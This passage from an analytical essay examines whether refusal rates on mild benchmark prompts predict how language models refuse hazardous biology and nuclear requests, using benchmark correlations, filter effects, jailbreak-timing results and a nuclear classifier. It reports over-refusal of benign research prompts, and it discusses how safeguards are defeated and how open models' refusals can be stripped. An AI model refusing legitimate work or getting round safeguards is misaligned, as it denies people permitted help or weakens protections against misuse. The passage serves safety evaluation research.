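The audit rejects a single trait for this test and these models, but it does not establish how many traits there are. Two AI judges graded the replies, and only a unanimous perfect score counted as a pass, so another grading method might produce a different structure. The 81 models were a convenience sample, and many came from the same developers. HarmBench's 56 chemical and biological items were not designed to test whether models would help with mass-casualty attacks, which limits what the audit can show about dangerous requests.

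### How well refusal tests agree with each other

Other studies differ on how unified refusal is. At one extreme, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, are close to one-dimensional, with the main dimension more than seven times as strong as the next.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared eight safety tests. Models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, as one would hope, since both are broad collections of harmful requests. But one factor explained only 47% of the variation across all eight tests, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers called these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

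Some of that spread is unsurprising, because one of the eight tests measures truthfulness and another measures over-refusal. The split among tests of harmful requests is more worrying. Do-Not-Answer, a well-known set of requests that models should decline, shared a factor with the truthfulness test, and that factor had almost no correlation (0.01) with refusal strictness. AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, shared the third factor with a health test, and that factor had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. AdvBench and the health test were also the only two of the eight that identified refusals by phrase matching, so the third factor may partly reflect the grading method.

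Wider evidence suggests that a test's format affects its results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and grouped the tests by the concept each was supposed to measure. Model rankings on tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, tests with a similar design agreed more closely than tests of the same concept. The correlation between a test of mild requests and a test of dangerous ones could therefore be weak because their formats differ or strong because they share a format.

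Averaging several tests seems to help. *SSP-Bench* (2026) introduces a new refusal test and compares it with existing ones. The reported correlations with individual tests range from −0.06 to 0.68, while the correlation with the average of the refusal tests is 0.73. Relying on a single low-stakes test risks results that reflect the peculiarities of that test.

A high score for strictness may also partly measure a tendency to refuse anything that looks harmful. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that did better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse at answering harmless requests with alarming wording (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). *SSP-Bench* likewise reports a correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, however, found almost no relation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The studies used different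 prompts and models, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Three levels of risk in biology

The biology test BioTIER comes closer to dangerous requests. Marshall and colleagues divided its prompts into three sets by risk. The highest-risk set has 249 prompts on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and they think models should refuse these for everyone except safety testers. Another 149 prompts concern dual-use research, meaning legitimate science that someone could misuse, and they would let models answer these for verified scientists. The third set is the 144 legitimate prompts that test for over-refusal.

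Models' refusal rates on the first two sets combined differed by as much as 91 percentage points, while almost every model passed almost everything on the three saturated HELM datasets. The comparison is imperfect because HELM's pool ends with models from late 2025, while Marshall and colleagues included many from 2026. But the two pools overlap enough to show that models can score nearly the same on easy harmful requests and still differ enormously on hazardous biology.

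Refusals in BioTIER were roughly nested. Models with higher refusal rates tended to refuse nearly all the prompts that models with lower rates refused, along with others. If the nesting were perfect, you could work out which prompts a model refused from the number alone. We would expect this pattern if refusals reflected a single trait. There were exceptions, notably Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and Grok 4.20, which refused a rather different set of prompts from models with similar totals.

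Marshall and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the differences between models. The largest pattern, how often a model refused overall, accounted for 61% of the variation. The second, which reflected the kind of prompt refused, accounted for 10%. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The analysis covered all 542 prompts, including the harmless ones, so the largest pattern reflects a general readiness to refuse biology prompts as well as caution about dangerous ones.

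A dominant trait would be reassuring if the prompts that models refused most readily were also the most dangerous. The most-refused prompts show some sign of this. Every model refused the same 10 of the 398 hazardous prompts in at least seven out of ten runs, and nine of those 10 came from the highest-risk set. But that set also contains the theme on which the best models did so poorly. Of the 52 models, 36 answered every prompt on that theme, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model overall, answered half.

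Because of that theme, the four strictest models did worse on the highest-risk prompts than on the dual-use ones. The breakdown of their failures gives these totals, counting a prompt as answered if the model refused it in six runs or fewer:

| Model | Highest-risk prompts answered | Dual-use prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 249 (4.4%) | 3 of 149 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 249 (6.8%) | 3 of 149 (2.0%) |
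| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 249 (7.2%) | 4 of 149 (2.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 of 249 (7.6%) | 5 of 149 (3.4%) |

The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can reliably refuse moderately risky requests and still be less reliable with riskier ones. The prompts in the weak theme are very dangerous and also very difficult in the item response theory sense, meaning that models are less likely to refuse them.

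### A worked example with 19 models

The protein-design test RefusalBench can be used to calculate the correlation between the same models' refusal rates on milder and more dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 groups of three prompts. Each group sets the same research task for three target proteins: a benign human protein, a "borderline" one from a seriously infectious organism, and a "dual-use" one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. In one group, the targets are a human growth-factor receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. All the prompts present the work as ordinary research.

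The 15 should-refuse prompts draw on the same records as the dual-use ones, but they openly ask for practical instructions for making something more harmful and give no defensive or medical purpose. In May 2026 the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models.

Weidener and colleagues do not report a correlation between the borderline and should-refuse results, but their tables contain everything needed to calculate one. Rank the models from least to most likely to refuse, and give tied models the average of the ranks they share:

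| Model | Borderline refused | Rank | Should-refuse refused | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.0% | 19 | 100% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.2% | 18 | 100% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.9% | 17 | 100% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 15.5 | 100% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5% | 15.5 | 100% | 16 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.0% | 14 | 100% | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 13 | 100% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15.7% | 12 | 10.7% | 5 |
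| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.5% | 11 | 72.0% | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6% | 9.5 | 96.0% | 12 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 9.5 | 48.0% | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.9% | 8 | 89.3% | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 5.5 | 73.3% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.4% | 5.5 | 45.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 5.5 | 14.7% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.4% | 5.5 | 1.3% | 2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 2 | 9.3% | 4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 2 | 1.3% | 2 |
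| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 2 | 1.3% | 2 |

The average rank is 10. For each model, subtract 10 from both ranks and multiply the two results. The products add up to 482.5. The squared differences from 10 add up to 562 for the borderline ranks and 540 for the should-refuse ranks. The rank correlation is therefore:

ρ = 482.5 / √(562 × 540) ≈ 0.88

The correlation of 0.88 is strong support for using the milder test for one purpose, which is choosing a model that passes the harder test. All seven models that refused more than half of the borderline prompts also refused every should-refuse prompt, so a buyer who insisted on a high borderline refusal rate would have chosen one that passed.

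A low refusal rate on borderline prompts is much less informative. Eleven models refused under 6% of the borderline prompts, but they refused anywhere from 1.3% to 96.0% of the should-refuse prompts. Four of them each refused 0.4% of the borderline prompts, yet they refused 1.3%, 14.7%, 45.3% and 73.3% of the should-refuse prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3 Super helped with nearly all the borderline research but usually declined when the harmful purpose was explicit. That is arguably how a model should behave, but a buyer who used the borderline test to screen out unsafe models would have rejected both.

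The high correlation comes largely from the gap between the seven strict models and the rest. Among the other 12, it falls to 0.60, and that figure depends on very few refusals, since 0.4% is one refusal in 235 attempts and 2.6% is six. Seven models scored 100% on the should-refuse test, so it can't show whether Kimi K2.6 is safer than GPT-5.5, although their borderline rates are 45 points apart.

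Refusals of benign prompts predict should-refuse behaviour almost as well as refusals of borderline prompts do. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.82 for benign prompts and 0.89 for dual-use prompts. Since models have no good reason to refuse benign prompts, much of all three correlations must reflect a general readiness to refuse this kind of biology. The clearest case is Kimi K2.6, which refused 91.5% of the benign prompts.

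Some of the 19 models share a developer, so they are not independent evidence. Four of the seven strict models come from Anthropic, and all of their refusals on the should-refuse prompts came back as filtered content. Their results may largely reflect one company's biology safeguards acting on both sets of prompts. Averaging each developer's models leaves 13 points with a correlation of 0.80 and a rough 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.94. Dropping Anthropic's models also gives a correlation of 0.80.

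GPT-5.4 Mini's results show how much the grading method can matter. The model refused 42.1% of the dual-use research prompts but only 10.7% of the should-refuse prompts, which were meant to be far easier to recognise as harmful. Three judge models graded the replies to the research prompts and counted indirect refusals, in which a model deflects or answers a safer version of the question. For the should-refuse prompts, a program counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty, was filtered, or had a strong refusal phrase in its first 600 characters, so it could easily miss an indirect refusal.

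Indirect refusals made up 14.9 points of GPT-5.4 Mini's 42.1% dual-use refusal rate. Without them the rate would be 27.2%, still well above 10.7%, so the different graders may explain part of the reversal but probably not all of it. Weidener and colleagues found that the two grading methods agreed closely, but they compared them on the research prompts. There were also only 15 should-refuse prompts, and sending each one five times does not make up for that.

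Results for later models look similar. On Weidener and colleagues' online leaderboard, Nemotron 3 Ultra refused 1% of the borderline prompts and about 93% of the should-refuse prompts, the latter calculated from its published scores. MiniMax M3 refused 17% of the borderline prompts and about 80% of the should-refuse prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% and 100%. Two of the three judge models had changed since the May results, so small differences from those results mean little.

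### A high correlation for the wrong reason

An even higher correlation comes from a test in which models refused the safer requests more often than the more dangerous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. In one hazardous task, the agent must plan how to produce a protein described in an attached file, and only the file reveals that the protein is toxic.

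Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the hazardous ones (the correlation was 0.91). Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

Wintermute and colleagues think the wording of the requests explains both results. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", which can set off a provider's filter. The hazardous tasks avoided the most obvious terms but still used technical language that a filter might pick up. A provider with a sensitive filter would then block more of both kinds of task. GPT-5.5's results fit this explanation because the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

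The explanation is an inference from the pattern of refusals, since the researchers did not reword the tasks to see what changed. The 16 combinations also involve only ten models from four companies, and half of the combinations use Anthropic's models. But if the explanation is right, the correlation is weak evidence of whether a model recognises danger. It would hold for requests that share the suspicious vocabulary but could disappear for others, such as requests for insults.

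### From everyday requests to dangerous ones

The milder prompts in both biology studies are about scientific research, much of it legitimate, so they are very different from the requests in a typical low-stakes test. None of the studies discussed here reports each model's refusal rates for both everyday objectionable requests and requests that experts had judged dangerous. HarmBench comes closest because it includes harassment and chemical or biological harm in one test, but it has the limits already described.

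Published averages allow a rough comparison for some older models. In the HELM data, OpenAI's 21 models passed 86.6% of the HarmBench items on average. The ten from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations must have averaged at least 72%, even if the other 11 passed every item. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that Marshall and colleagues tested each refused less than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts.

GPT-5 mini, a newer model, shows a similar gap. It refused about 94% of the 191 HarmBench items in Jordan's August 2026 experiment but only 46.9% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in April. The dates and graders differ, and a developer might reasonably choose to answer some of BioTIER's dual-use prompts. Still, the gaps are too large for a refusal rate on a general test to serve as an estimate of the rate on hazardous biology.

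These comparisons measure how often models refuse, but a buyer choosing between models only needs to know how they rank. The correlations between HarmBench's categories suggest that a general test would get the ranking partly right. The correlation between refusals on a general test and refusals of dangerous requests is probably positive but weaker than the 0.88 found within biology, mainly because a general test does not trigger providers' biology filters.

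How models rank can also depend on which dangerous requests they are given. Kimi K2.6 refused more than nine in ten of RefusalBench's research prompts and all of its should-refuse prompts, which put it level with the strictest models. When Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER on it a few weeks later, it refused less than 30% of the hazardous prompts. The two teams may have reached the model through services with different filters, and for RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues also told each model that it was a computational biology assistant. Whatever the cause, a low-stakes test that predicted Kimi K2.6's result on one of these tests would have been far off on the other.

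## When safeguards change, do both kinds of refusal change together?

A developer who has just changed a safeguard can learn from comparing how the same system responds to both mild and dangerous requests before and after the change. Correlations across models are of little help here.

Few published comparisons report both kinds of refusal before and after a change in safeguards. Most that do are from biology, and their milder prompts are legitimate research questions, so they only show whether over-refusal changes along with refusal of dangerous requests. Nobody appears to have published the same figures for requests such as insults.

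### A stricter version of Claude

Weidener and colleagues sent the same protein-design prompts to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Version 4.7 was much stricter than the other two. It refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, up from 33.3% for 4.6. On borderline prompts the refusal rate rose from 91.5% to 96.2%, and on dual-use prompts it stayed at 100%.

Nearly all the changes were toward refusal. In 703 matched runs, Opus 4.7 refused 112 times where 4.6 had answered, and answered only once where 4.6 had refused. Counting a prompt as refused when the model refused it in most of its five runs, 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had not, of which 21 were benign and two borderline. Most of the 21 were requests to design a protein, a protein sequence or something that binds to a human protein.

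Weidener and colleagues call the update a step backwards because it placed a heavy burden on legitimate researchers without improving detection of dual-use requests. The burden is clear, but the lack of improvement is harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and every prompt in the openly harmful set, so this test could not have shown whether the update made the model better at recognising danger.

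On the biology test BioTIER, refusal rates for hazardous prompts have slightly more room to rise. Marshall and colleagues measured them at 94.1% for Opus 4.6 and 95.5% for Opus 4.7. Over-refusal of legitimate prompts rose from between 10.6% and 13.7% for Opus 4.6 to 21.3% for Opus 4.7. With Opus 4.8, over-refusal returned to the earlier range, and the refusal rate for hazardous prompts was 94.9%. Over-refusal therefore rose by roughly 8 to 11 points and then fell by about as much, while hazardous refusal moved by about a point each time, which could easily be chance.

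### The same model, weeks later

Providers also change safeguards without releasing a new version. The table lists Marshall and colleagues' July 2026 repeat runs alongside the Claude updates.

| Change | Refusal of benign or legitimate prompts (points) | Refusal of dual-use or hazardous prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, RefusalBench | +43.3 | 0 (already 100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, BioTIER | +8 to +11 | +1.4 |
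| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, BioTIER | −8 to −11 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May to July | within about 2 | +28.0 |
| GPT-5.5, May to July | within about 2 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4.20, May to July | within about 2 | −12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May to July | within about 2 | +0.1 |

The table has too few independent changes to calculate a useful R², since the first two rows describe the same update and four of the seven rows come from one company. Still, every large shift in one column comes with little or no shift in the other, as we would expect if the association were weak.

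The changes in the repeat runs were spread across most of the hazardous themes and mostly went in the same direction within each model. This looks more like a company adjusting its biology safeguards as a whole than patching a particular gap. Gemini's July refusals came almost entirely from the provider's interface. If the model behind the interface behaved as it had before, the new filter must have stopped about half of the answers the model would otherwise have given (28 of 54.5 points).

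Marshall and colleagues take the Gemini result as evidence that a company can make a model safer without making it less useful. That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who tests safeguards with mild requests. A well-targeted safeguard doesn't change how the model responds to those requests, so the better the targeting, the less of the safeguard's effect the test can detect.

Tests that use only legitimate questions can also miss weakened safeguards. Someone who tracked GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.20 using only legitimate biology questions would have seen stable behavior, even though each model had started to answer more than a tenth of the hazardous prompts it used to refuse.

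Larger changes between model generations also seem to have been uneven. OpenAI's GPT-4 models refused about 11–26% of the hazardous biology prompts and GPT-5 refused 73.4%, a rise of at least 47 points. On the general test HarmBench, the company's older models already averaged at least 72%, so that average could rise by at most 28 points. The two tests used different graders, and choosing different models could shrink the gap by a quarter. Still, a researcher who followed only the general score would have underestimated how much had changed in biology.

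### Why a filter for one subject breaks the link

A system refuses a request if a filter stops it or the model itself declines. If the two act independently:

refusal rate = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − m)

Here f is the share of requests that the filter stops, and m is the share that the model would decline on its own. Suppose a filter ignores mild requests and stops 90% of dangerous ones, and the model alone would decline half of each. The system then refuses 50% of mild requests and 95% of dangerous ones. Three changes to it have very different effects:

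| Change | Mild requests refused | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Better training raises m from 50% to 70% | 50% → 70% | 95% → 97% |
| A better filter stops 98% of dangerous requests | 50% → 50% | 95% → 99% |
| The company removes the filter | 50% → 50% | 95% → 50% |

The training adds 20 points to mild refusal but only two to dangerous refusal, because the filter was already catching most of what the model missed. Removing the filter is by far the most important change, yet it does not affect mild refusal. In practice, the filter and the model probably miss some of the same requests, which would change the figures for dangerous requests but not the pattern for mild ones.

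Anthropic's models allow an approximate comparison with and without such a safeguard. In May 2025 the company activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of measures against misuse, and Marshall and colleagues attribute much of the difference between Claude models to them. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the hazardous biology prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, refused 28.1%. Haiku 4.5 similarly trailed the larger models in its family. These models also differ in other ways, including size, so the protections may not explain the whole gap. But it seems very unlikely that related models would also differ by 60 points in how often they refuse to write an insult.

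Companies add these protections when they judge that a model has a particular dangerous ability. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic applied protections equivalent to Level 3 to Opus 4.8 in 2026 because the model might plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5's capability as "High" in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it describes extra protections around AI agents that look for software flaws. None of these judgements concerns rude or offensive content.

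In the agent experiment by Wintermute and colleagues, most of GPT-5.5's refusals of routine biology tasks came from OpenAI's filter. A mild test on another subject would mostly measure refusals by the model itself, which were much rarer.

Weidener and colleagues found another sign that filters and trained refusal respond to different things. They gave five models a sample of 36 prompts under four alternative sets of general instructions. The two Anthropic models refused all the borderline and dual-use prompts whatever the instructions. The other three, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, normally refused almost nothing, but their refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points depending on the instructions. Changing the instructions can apparently leave a safeguard that reacts to a request's subject unaffected, even when it greatly changes the behaviour of models without one.

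Safeguards can be uneven even within a subject. Anthropic's models refused every borderline request for protein design, but only 35% of borderline requests to write analysis scripts. Weidener and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had chosen to allow scripts or had overlooked them. Either way, a low-stakes test would need to match the dangerous request in task as well as topic.

### Five hours against ten minutes

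Refusal rates measure how often a model declines when someone asks plainly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how hard it is to defeat their safeguards. Its specialists attack a model and record how long they need to find a method that reliably gets it to answer many different harmful requests.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) reported that defeating the same model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies, who works at the Institute, attributed the difference to companies investing specifically in safeguards against a narrow set of misuse requests.

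The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar explanation. Some parts of a safeguard, such as an additional model that monitors conversations, may cover only one category of request. The report also suggests that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to protect, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Even within a protected category, the Institute's testers found that models answered some malicious requests without any attack.

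Progress over time has been just as uneven. The time needed to defeat the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute saw much less progress in other domains and notes that improvement can look rapid or very limited depending on the systems and categories measured. A researcher who tracked safety over those six months with requests from an unprotected category could have missed the fortyfold improvement in the biological safeguards.

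The Institute found little sign that smarter models resist misuse better across the board, with refusals of mild and dangerous requests improving together. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance seems to depend on how much work a company puts into its defences, and companies choose where to direct that work.

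Davies describes the time needed to defeat a safeguard as a rough measure, and these figures come from one expert team testing systems released up to October 2025. They measure resistance to determined attackers, so a model could show a large gap between the two categories and still refuse plain requests equally often in both. The "other categories" are also not necessarily low-stakes. The comparison is best read as showing how far protection can differ between subjects on a single model, which is enough to show that no one subject can be treated as a sample of the rest.

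### Does refusal training carry over to other harms?

Training seems more likely than a filter to have broad effects, because it changes the model that answers every request. There is decent evidence that training has such effects, but little of that evidence concerns dangerous requests.

A general change in training can shift safety in the same direction across several categories, but by different amounts. For example, OpenAI moved from training models to refuse towards training them to give the most helpful safe answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that safety then held steady or improved in all four groups of harmful prompts it examined: illicit activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive topics. In the controlled experiments, the gains were largest for illicit and sensitive requests from users with malicious intent.

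That result also shows a problem with counting refusals. A model that learns to answer the harmless part of a request may refuse less often and still be safer, so a drop in refusals on a low-stakes test doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less safe.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two versions of a method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies. One is standard, and the other introduces the training material in stages. Categories that the training mostly neglected, each making up less than 5% of its data, supplied 38.6% of the test prompts.

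| Harm category | Harmful replies, standard training | Harmful replies, staged training |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% of the training data | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Less than 5% of the training data | 29.7% | 7.5% |

Staged training cut harmful replies by about three-quarters in both common and rare categories, so its benefit carried over to the rare ones. But with either method, a model was nearly twice as likely to give a harmful reply in a rare category as in a common one. Measuring only the common categories would have shown the improvement but underestimated the remaining risk in the rare ones. The rare categories may also have been harder. Training included at least some examples of most kinds of harm, so these results may not apply to kinds that are absent from training.

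*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) comes closer to testing a harm category that was absent from training. It trained safety components on drugs and weapons, psychological harm, cybercrime and economic crime, and also scored the models on physical harm. When the number of training examples per category rose from 20 to 100, one version's safety score for physical harm rose from 80.0 to 87.8. Two other versions improved less, from 82.5 to 85.7 and from 86.6 to 86.9. So training on some harms probably helps with another, but the extra examples substantially improved only one of the three versions. The categories also overlap somewhat, since a request about weapons may well involve physical harm.

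*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), an older study, found similarly mixed results. It distinguished "global" harms, which people recognise as harmful almost anywhere, from "local" harms, which depend on a language or culture. One model trained only on local harms had the lowest level of harmful replies, a relative reduction of 71.1%. More often than not, though, training on local harms helped most with local harms, and the paper calls for further research into how the two kinds of harm differ.

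Refusal training can also carry over to harmless requests that share wording with the training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to refuse harmless phrases that appeared in those requests, such as a plea for help. When the researchers reworded the phrases to be less like the training examples, the models refused them less often. If refusal spreads partly through wording, new training will strongly affect how models respond to a mild test written in the style of the training data, but it may not have as strong an effect on their responses to a dangerous request written in laboratory language.

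Carry-over is not guaranteed even between everyday harms, as the fall in refusals after the *PsychoSafe* training showed.

A clean experiment would remove the dangerous category from the training data and test only that category. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which studies how to disable harmful output, shows how to build such a split. A model labelled each example with every category it belonged to. The researchers then dropped training examples that also fell into the test category and checked the rest by hand. They cleaned the test set the same way. None of the training studies above used a split this strict to train on trivial requests, such as insults, and test on requests that experts had judged capable of causing mass casualties.

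### A public test checked against withheld questions

Researchers have once or twice compared publishable material with more sensitive material. The clearest case tested what models know about weapons rather than what they refuse. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They could not publish the most dangerous knowledge, so they asked about its precursors, components and closely related topics. While writing the questions, they withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to release.

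They then applied an *unlearning* method, which removes a model's knowledge of a subject, to two open models. On the public biology questions, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi-34B. Guessing would give 25%. Both models were about as accurate on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

A low-stakes refusal test needs this kind of result. The researchers made a change and measured about the same effect on the milder, public questions as on the more dangerous, withheld ones. But they tested one method on two models, which gives only two data points, and both effects were large. The results cannot show whether a smaller effect on the public questions would also have predicted the effect on the withheld ones.

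The public and withheld questions were also similar, since they covered the same subject in the same format and came from the same project. The method was fairly blunt too, and greatly reduced the models' knowledge of introductory virology, which Li and colleagues would have preferred to keep. An intervention that removes most of a subject can be expected to remove its most sensitive parts as well, but a narrow filter or a small change in training may not.

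So the study gives some support for using moderately hazardous biology questions as a stand-in for more hazardous ones, at least for knowledge. It provides no evidence on whether requests for insults would also work as a stand-in.

### A nuclear filter meets real conversations

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) faced a harder version of the same problem. They wanted to build a *classifier*, a model that sorts conversations into categories, to pick out worrying discussions of nuclear weapons. But the NNSA could not share classified information about the weapons, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations.

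According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that Anthropic was allowed to see. The company used the list to build the classifier and to write artificial test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made corrections.

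In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All the errors were missed worrying prompts, so the same prompts make up 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of the worrying part, which means that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still flag none of them.

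Real traffic has a very different mix of worrying and harmless conversations from the artificial prompts. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is worrying and that the false-alarm rate is 1%. Among 10,000 nuclear conversations, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the ten worrying ones and also flag about 100 harmless ones. Most of its flags would then be wrong, despite its excellent result on the artificial prompts.

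*Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, August 2025) reported that Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of its traffic. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news during a period of tension in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

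Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well outside the laboratory, which may be true, but it gives no error rates for real traffic. Its staff were sending deliberately worrying prompts, which were presumably more like the artificial prompts than a cautious user's questions would be. Missed conversations are especially hard to count because nobody knows which unflagged conversations should have been flagged.

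Real conversations produced a type of error that had not appeared in the test, even though the test prompts covered the same subject and government experts had checked them. The difference between everyday objectionable requests and nuclear ones is much bigger, and nobody has checked it in this way.

### Which way mild tests err

A general test of everyday harms will usually understate how often a heavily protected system refuses dangerous requests in the subjects its filters cover. The test measures the model's trained refusal and misses most of the extra protection. The five-hour and ten-minute results fit this, as does the gap between Claude models with and without the strongest biological safeguards.

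That holds only for the covered subjects. Requests about other dangerous subjects may meet no filter, and then there is no extra protection beyond what the mild score reflects. The strictest Claude models still answered many of the prompts on one hazardous biology theme, so there can be gaps even in a subject that a company has tried hard to protect.

For lightly protected systems, low-stakes tests tend to err the other way, overestimating how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse openly offensive or criminal requests, which are easy to recognise, but technical requests often get through. GPT-5 mini's high refusal rate on HarmBench, for example, would have been a far too optimistic predictor of its refusals on hazardous biology.

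Many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably have the same problem. Of those that Marshall and colleagues tested, GPT-oss 120B refused the most hazardous prompts, at 47.1%, and GLM 5.2 refused 33.4%. These rates are for the models as their developers released them. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter, so even an accurate refusal rate overstates the protection against someone determined to misuse the model.

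Whether a mild test overstates or understates a model's danger also depends on what makes its requests mild. A test built from respectable research questions would have made Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3 Super look more dangerous than they were, since both usually declined the openly harmful prompts in RefusalBench. A test built from insults and racist jokes can make a model look safer than it is, because a model can learn to refuse these blatant but trivial requests without learning to refuse requests about pathogens.

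When evaluators track a system over time, the most serious error is likely to occur if the system is well protected. If its provider weakens a biology filter, refusal of dangerous requests can fall sharply while the score on mild requests stays the same. An evaluator used to treating that score as an underestimate of how often the system refuses dangerous requests would have no warning that it had become an overestimate.

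## Do mild and dangerous requests set off the same process inside a model?

Few studies have measured refusals of both mild and dangerous requests before and after the same change to a model, so it would help to know what produces refusals. Doctors trust disease-free survival in colon cancer partly because they understand how recurrence leads to death. Similarly, if one process inside a model produced both kinds of refusal, anything that altered the process should alter both, and a low-stakes test could detect the change.

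A shared process would not be enough to make a low-stakes refusal test valid, because other processes can also affect the outcome. The drug torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol, a sound surrogate for heart disease risk, but still did harm, probably through a separate mechanism. Similarly, a provider's external filter acts outside the model. The shared process also can't protect against a dangerous request that doesn't trigger it.

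### Recognising harm and declining to help

Refusing a request because it is harmful takes two steps. The model's internal processing has to distinguish the request from harmless ones (recognition), and the model then has to decline. Ignoring refusals of requests that the model has not recognised as harmful:

refusal rate = r × d

Here r is the share of requests that the model recognises as harmful, and d is the share of those that it declines.

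Suppose a model recognises every mild request but only half of the dangerous ones, because the rest look like ordinary chemistry. If it declines 80% of the requests it recognises, it refuses 80% of mild requests and 40% of dangerous ones. Training it to decline 95% of the requests it recognises would add 15 percentage points to its refusal rate on mild requests and 7.5 to its rate on dangerous ones. A low-stakes test would detect this improvement but overstate the gain on dangerous requests. If training instead raised recognition of dangerous requests from 50% to 90%, refusal of dangerous requests would rise from 40% to 72%, while refusal of mild requests would stay at 80%.

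Low-stakes tests are therefore most useful for detecting changes in a model's tendency to decline, provided that the same tendency affects how it responds to both mild and dangerous requests. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have some evidence on whether it does.

### One direction for refusal, then several

A language model computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each piece of text it processes. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other to get a *direction*, a pattern of change that separates the two groups. *Cosine similarity* measures how alike two directions are, from 1 (identical) through about 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Researchers can also strengthen a direction while the model is running, which they call *steering*, to see whether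 it affects the reply.

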